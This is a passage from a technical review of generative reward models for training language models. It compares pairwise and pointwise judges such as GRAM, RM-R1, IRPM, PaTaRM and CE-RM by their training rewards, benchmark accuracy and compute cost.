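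| DeepSeek-GRM | One or several | Critique, then a score for each | Repeated scores |
| J1 (pointwise form), IRPM, PaTaRM, CE-RM | One | Reasoning, then one score | Repeated scores |

All of these models can produce winner labels and hard win rates, and the pointwise judges do so with the least computation. Only GRAM gives, in a single pass, a preference probability that written reasoning hasn't pushed towards 0 or 1. With the others, a developer has to repeat the judgement to estimate that probability.

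Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained their model in two stages. It first learned to write two different responses to a prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then to output A or B for the better of two responses. To score a single response, GRAM compares it with a reference in both orders and averages the two probabilities. The training target for the winner's label is 0.90 instead of 1, a technique called label smoothing. With $d$ as the winner's logit minus the loser's, the loss becomes

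$$-\log\sigma(d)+0.1\,d,$$

which is lowest at $d=2.20$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on large differences. It stops the judge from becoming ever more confident but, like IPO with winner labels, sets the same target for every pair. An 8-billion-parameter GRAM was 5.1 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary generative model trained on the same data, and 11.0 points more accurate than a scalar one.

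RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Models, both from 2025, treat judging as a reasoning problem. On reasoning questions, RM-R1 works out its own answer before comparing the two responses. DeepSeek-GRM, also from 2025, writes its own principles and a critique before scoring. It can score one response or several together, so *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it as pointwise and *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists it as pairwise.

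J1 (2025) allows a comparison of the two formats because it has a pairwise version, which reads both answers together, and a version that scores each answer separately, both trained on the same amount of data. In results that Hu and colleagues collected, the 70-billion-parameter J1 judged 72.9% of pairs correctly in the pairwise format and 65.0% with separate scoring on PPE Correctness, a set of answers to checkable problems. On JudgeBench, both versions scored 60.0%. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise version did better than separate scoring on PPE Correctness (59.2% against 53.8%) but much worse on JudgeBench (42.0% against 57.7%). The 42.0% result is below chance, probably because the test penalised verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

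### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

A developer can train a judge on winner labels by having it score each response separately and rewarding it when the preferred response gets the higher score.

#### IRPM step by step

Song and colleagues use this approach in IRPM (intergroup relative preference modeling). Their data come from HelpSteer3, in which people marked how much better the preferred response was. The team removed very long pairs and those with only a slight preference, which left about 21,000 pairs.

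For each pair, the judge reads the preferred response alone and writes four critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. It then does the same for the rejected response. Suppose it gives the following scores.

| Response | Four scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6.5 |
| Rejected | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5.5 |

A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's mean score of 5.5, and −1 otherwise, so 8, 7 and 6 earn +1 and 5 earns −1. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's mean of 6.5, so 6, 5 and 4 earn +1 and 7 earns −1. If people marked the preferred response as much better, a score must be above or below the other mean by more than one point, so only 8 and 7 for the preferred response and 5 and 4 for the rejected one earn +1.

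GRPO then computes advantages separately within each group of four. In the first case, the successful critiques in each group get an advantage of 0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. The judge learns to write critiques that raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's, without seeing the two together.

#### Why a softer reward failed

A smoother reward uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Each score $s_c$ for the preferred response receives the average of $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$ over the rejected response's scores $s_r$. When Song and colleagues trained with this reward, the scores spread toward the ends of the scale and training collapsed.

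GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps to explain the failure. Suppose the four scores for the preferred response are 9, 9, 9 and 10, and all four for the rejected response are 2. Every score is on the correct side of the other response's mean, so the IRPM rewards are all +1, the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the judge. With the softer reward, a 9 gets 0.9991 and a 10 gets 0.9997. GRPO turns that difference into advantages of −0.58 for each 9 and 1.73 for the 10, so the judge learns to give a 10.

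*Think Before You Score* reports the same drift to the extremes in a judge of generated images. To counter this, it also compares each score with the other group's mean plus a margin, and gives no extra reward for going beyond that margin.

#### Benchmark results

Song and colleagues averaged accuracy over four benchmarks: RewardBench, JudgeBench, PPE and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style. IRPM raised the average of Qwen3-8B from 69.0% to 74.9% and that of Qwen3-32B from 73.8% to 77.2%. The strongest pairwise judge in their comparison, a 32-billion-parameter J1, scored 81.8%. Averaging eight scores per response raised IRPM's average to 81.4%, partly by reducing ties from 8.2% of pairs to 0.5%.

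A more controlled comparison used judges trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

The two generative judges perform almost equally well on average, though each is clearly ahead on one test. With Qwen3-8B and equal numbers of sampled judgements in training, the pairwise judge was ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Learning to score responses separately therefore slightly reduces accuracy.

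The low result for the Bradley–Terry model conflicts with Feng and colleagues' finding that such models beat judges trained with GRPO. Their GRPO judges had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and no preparatory training on examples. But they also tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had such training. It was right on 62.7% of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics, and further training on their data hardly helped.

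Their own method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and adds written reasoning. The judge critiques one response at a time, and the response's strength is the probability that the judge would then answer "Yes" to "Is this response good?" Trained from the same starting model as RM-R1, it scored 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4%. Pairs that the judge currently ranks wrongly count for more in training, as they do in DPO. Removing that weighting from a smaller judge lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%, which suggests that written reasoning doesn't make up for a weak training signal in small models.

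#### Training a policy with IRPM

Song and colleagues then used the 32-billion-parameter judge to train Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with a Reward Reasoning Model or with Skywork, a scalar reward model. IRPM beat RM-R1 only when four scores were averaged per response, which gave 56.6%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B improved from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% it reached when trained with the correct answers.

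All of these questions have correct answers, so the results don't show how well the judge would train a model to write stories or give advice.

The table gives the measured times for judges trained from the same model on the same data.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judging, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 h | 38 h | 133 s |
| RM-R1 | 60 h | 108 h | 560 s |
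| IRPM | 82 h | 47 h | 210 s |

IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1, but it shortened policy training by more than the extra time. Judge training used eight GPUs and policy training used sixteen, so the two stages together took about 1,410 GPU-hours with IRPM, 2,210 with RM-R1 and 780 with the Bradley–Terry model. IRPM's saving over RM-R1 would be larger for a developer who used the same judge to train several policies.

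However, these times are apparently for one score per response, and the version that beat RM-R1 used four. Song and colleagues describe the four-score version as having the same computing budget as the pairwise judges. Their experiments therefore support the claim that their judge can use less compute than RM-R1 or outperform it, but not that it can do both at once.

#### PaTaRM

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same reward as IRPM. Its judge also applies a rubric, with one part fixed for the type of task and another that the judge writes for each prompt and response.

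They disagree with Song and colleagues about the size of the reward. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training when it received a constant 1.3 for any score on the right side of the other response's mean score. Training stayed stable when the judge received 1.2 for a lead of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. This graded reward has only two levels, so it gives the judge no reason to push scores to the ends of the scale, which may be why it avoided the failure of IRPM's softer version. IRPM's reward is also constant but stayed stable, and differences in rubrics and data may explain why.

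Jian and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data for comparison. They also had each judge choose the best of eight answers by Qwen3-4B to prompts from AlpacaEval. The last column gives the chosen answers' win rate against GPT-4.1 nano. Answers chosen at random had a win rate of 14.2%.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% |
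| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 78.7% | 20.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9% | 70.9% | 15.7% |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 80.3% | 20.3% |

PaTaRM was less accurate on RewardBench but chose much better answers. When GPT-4o mini wrote the eight answers, the differences shrank to less than one point.

Training with the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM also produced better policies than training with a Skywork model of the same size. On InfoBench, which breaks instructions into separate checks, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 66.7% to 84.3% with PaTaRM and to 78.7% with Skywork.

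#### CE-RM

The judge in CE-RM writes criteria for a prompt before it sees any response, then uses them to score every response to that prompt. Hu and colleagues first tested this with Qwen3-Max, without any training. Fixed criteria improved on plain scoring by 0.6 points on RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, and by about 3 points on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which have four and six. Using the same criteria for every response apparently matters more when the judge has more responses to rank.

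For each training pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score both responses twice. A score's reward is its hard win rate against the other response's scores under the same criteria. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of these comparisons that the preferred response wins, so the judge also learns to write criteria that separate good responses from bad ones.

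The finished judge has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 5,700 pairs. Hu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B with groups of eight responses, which raised the model's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 14.4 to 49.1. Training with a similar judge that wrote new criteria for each response gave a score of 39.9, and training with CompassJudger, a pointwise judge eight times larger, gave 39.4.

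#### Pairs as extra lessons

Pairs can also help a pointwise judge through ordinary supervised training. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) took responses labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations, and had a language model write a close counterpart to each with the opposite label. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on single responses scored 87.9 on macro-F1, their accuracy measure, and adding pairs to the training data raised this to 90.4. Training on pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5, so skill at comparing doesn't automatically carry over to scoring.

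### Should generative judges rank or score?

Researchers disagree about whether to change generative judges' verdicts on pairs or GRPO's need for a single reward for each response. Both sides accept that generative judges have done better on benchmarks than in training, and both blame the mismatch between those verdicts and that reward.

Some researchers would keep the pairwise comparisons but change how they are turned into a reward. *RRC* argues that generative judges are good at ranking, so developers should use their verdicts to rank the whole group of responses. Jia and colleagues likewise describe their judge as built for relative comparison rather than absolute scoring, although their method, BRPO, uses only a win or loss against one response.

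Other researchers would change the judge instead. Hu and colleagues argue that pairwise judging is a main reason for the gap between judges' benchmark results and their usefulness in supplying rewards. Most preference data and many benchmarks consist of pairs, so a pairwise judge does the same task in testing as in its own training, but a different one when it supplies rewards. Jian and colleagues add that converting comparisons into absolute rewards introduces errors and makes training less stable.

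The gap between judges' results on stored pairs and their results in training also occurs with pointwise judges. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the pointwise judge did better than the pairwise one on stored pairs but worse in training. The judges with misleading RewardBench results in Jian and colleagues' experiments were also pointwise. Testing judges on pairs doesn't necessarily make a benchmark misleading, since RM-Bench also uses pairs and correctly placed PaTaRM above both the Bradley–Terry models and Skywork.

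The experiments that each side cites differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Judge | Pairs used to train it | Rivals in policy training | Policy's task | Judge calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRC | Pairwise, 3B or 8B | 40,500 | Scalar | Chat | 3.5 to 64 |
| Jia and colleagues | Pairwise, 32B | 10,000 | Scalar | Chinese writing | About 1 |
| Song and colleagues | Pointwise, 32B | 21,000 | Pairwise and scalar | Multiple-choice questions | 1 or 4 |
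| Jian and colleagues | Pointwise, 8B | 38,000 | Scalar | Following instructions | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pointwise, 4B | 5,700 | Pointwise generative | Difficult prompts, creative writing | 1 or 4 |

In the two studies that favour comparison, the pairwise judges beat scalar reward models, which write no reasoning. Neither study shows that a pairwise judge is better than a pointwise judge that writes a critique first. Jia and colleagues also trained their scalar model on all 200,000 pairs but their pairwise judge on a filtered subset.

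Hu and colleagues blame pairwise judging, but they didn't include a pairwise judge in their policy training. Their results are good evidence for fixed criteria, since the judge without fixed criteria did clearly worse. But a pairwise judge could use fixed criteria too. Jian and colleagues' own results also show some benefit from comparison. When they gave PaTaRM both responses at once, with no further training, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the smaller model and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the larger one. Some of that gain may come from avoiding tied scores.

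Only Song and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of generative judge, but the pairwise judges in their accuracy test were apparently the published versions. Those were trained on 73,000 pairs (RM-R1) and 420,000 pairs (the Reward Reasoning Model), compared with 21,000 for IRPM. Song and colleagues also trained two judges from Qwen3-32B on the same data, and these scored within a point of each other on benchmarks. A fairer test would use each of these two judges to train a policy on open-ended prompts, with the same number of tokens for each.
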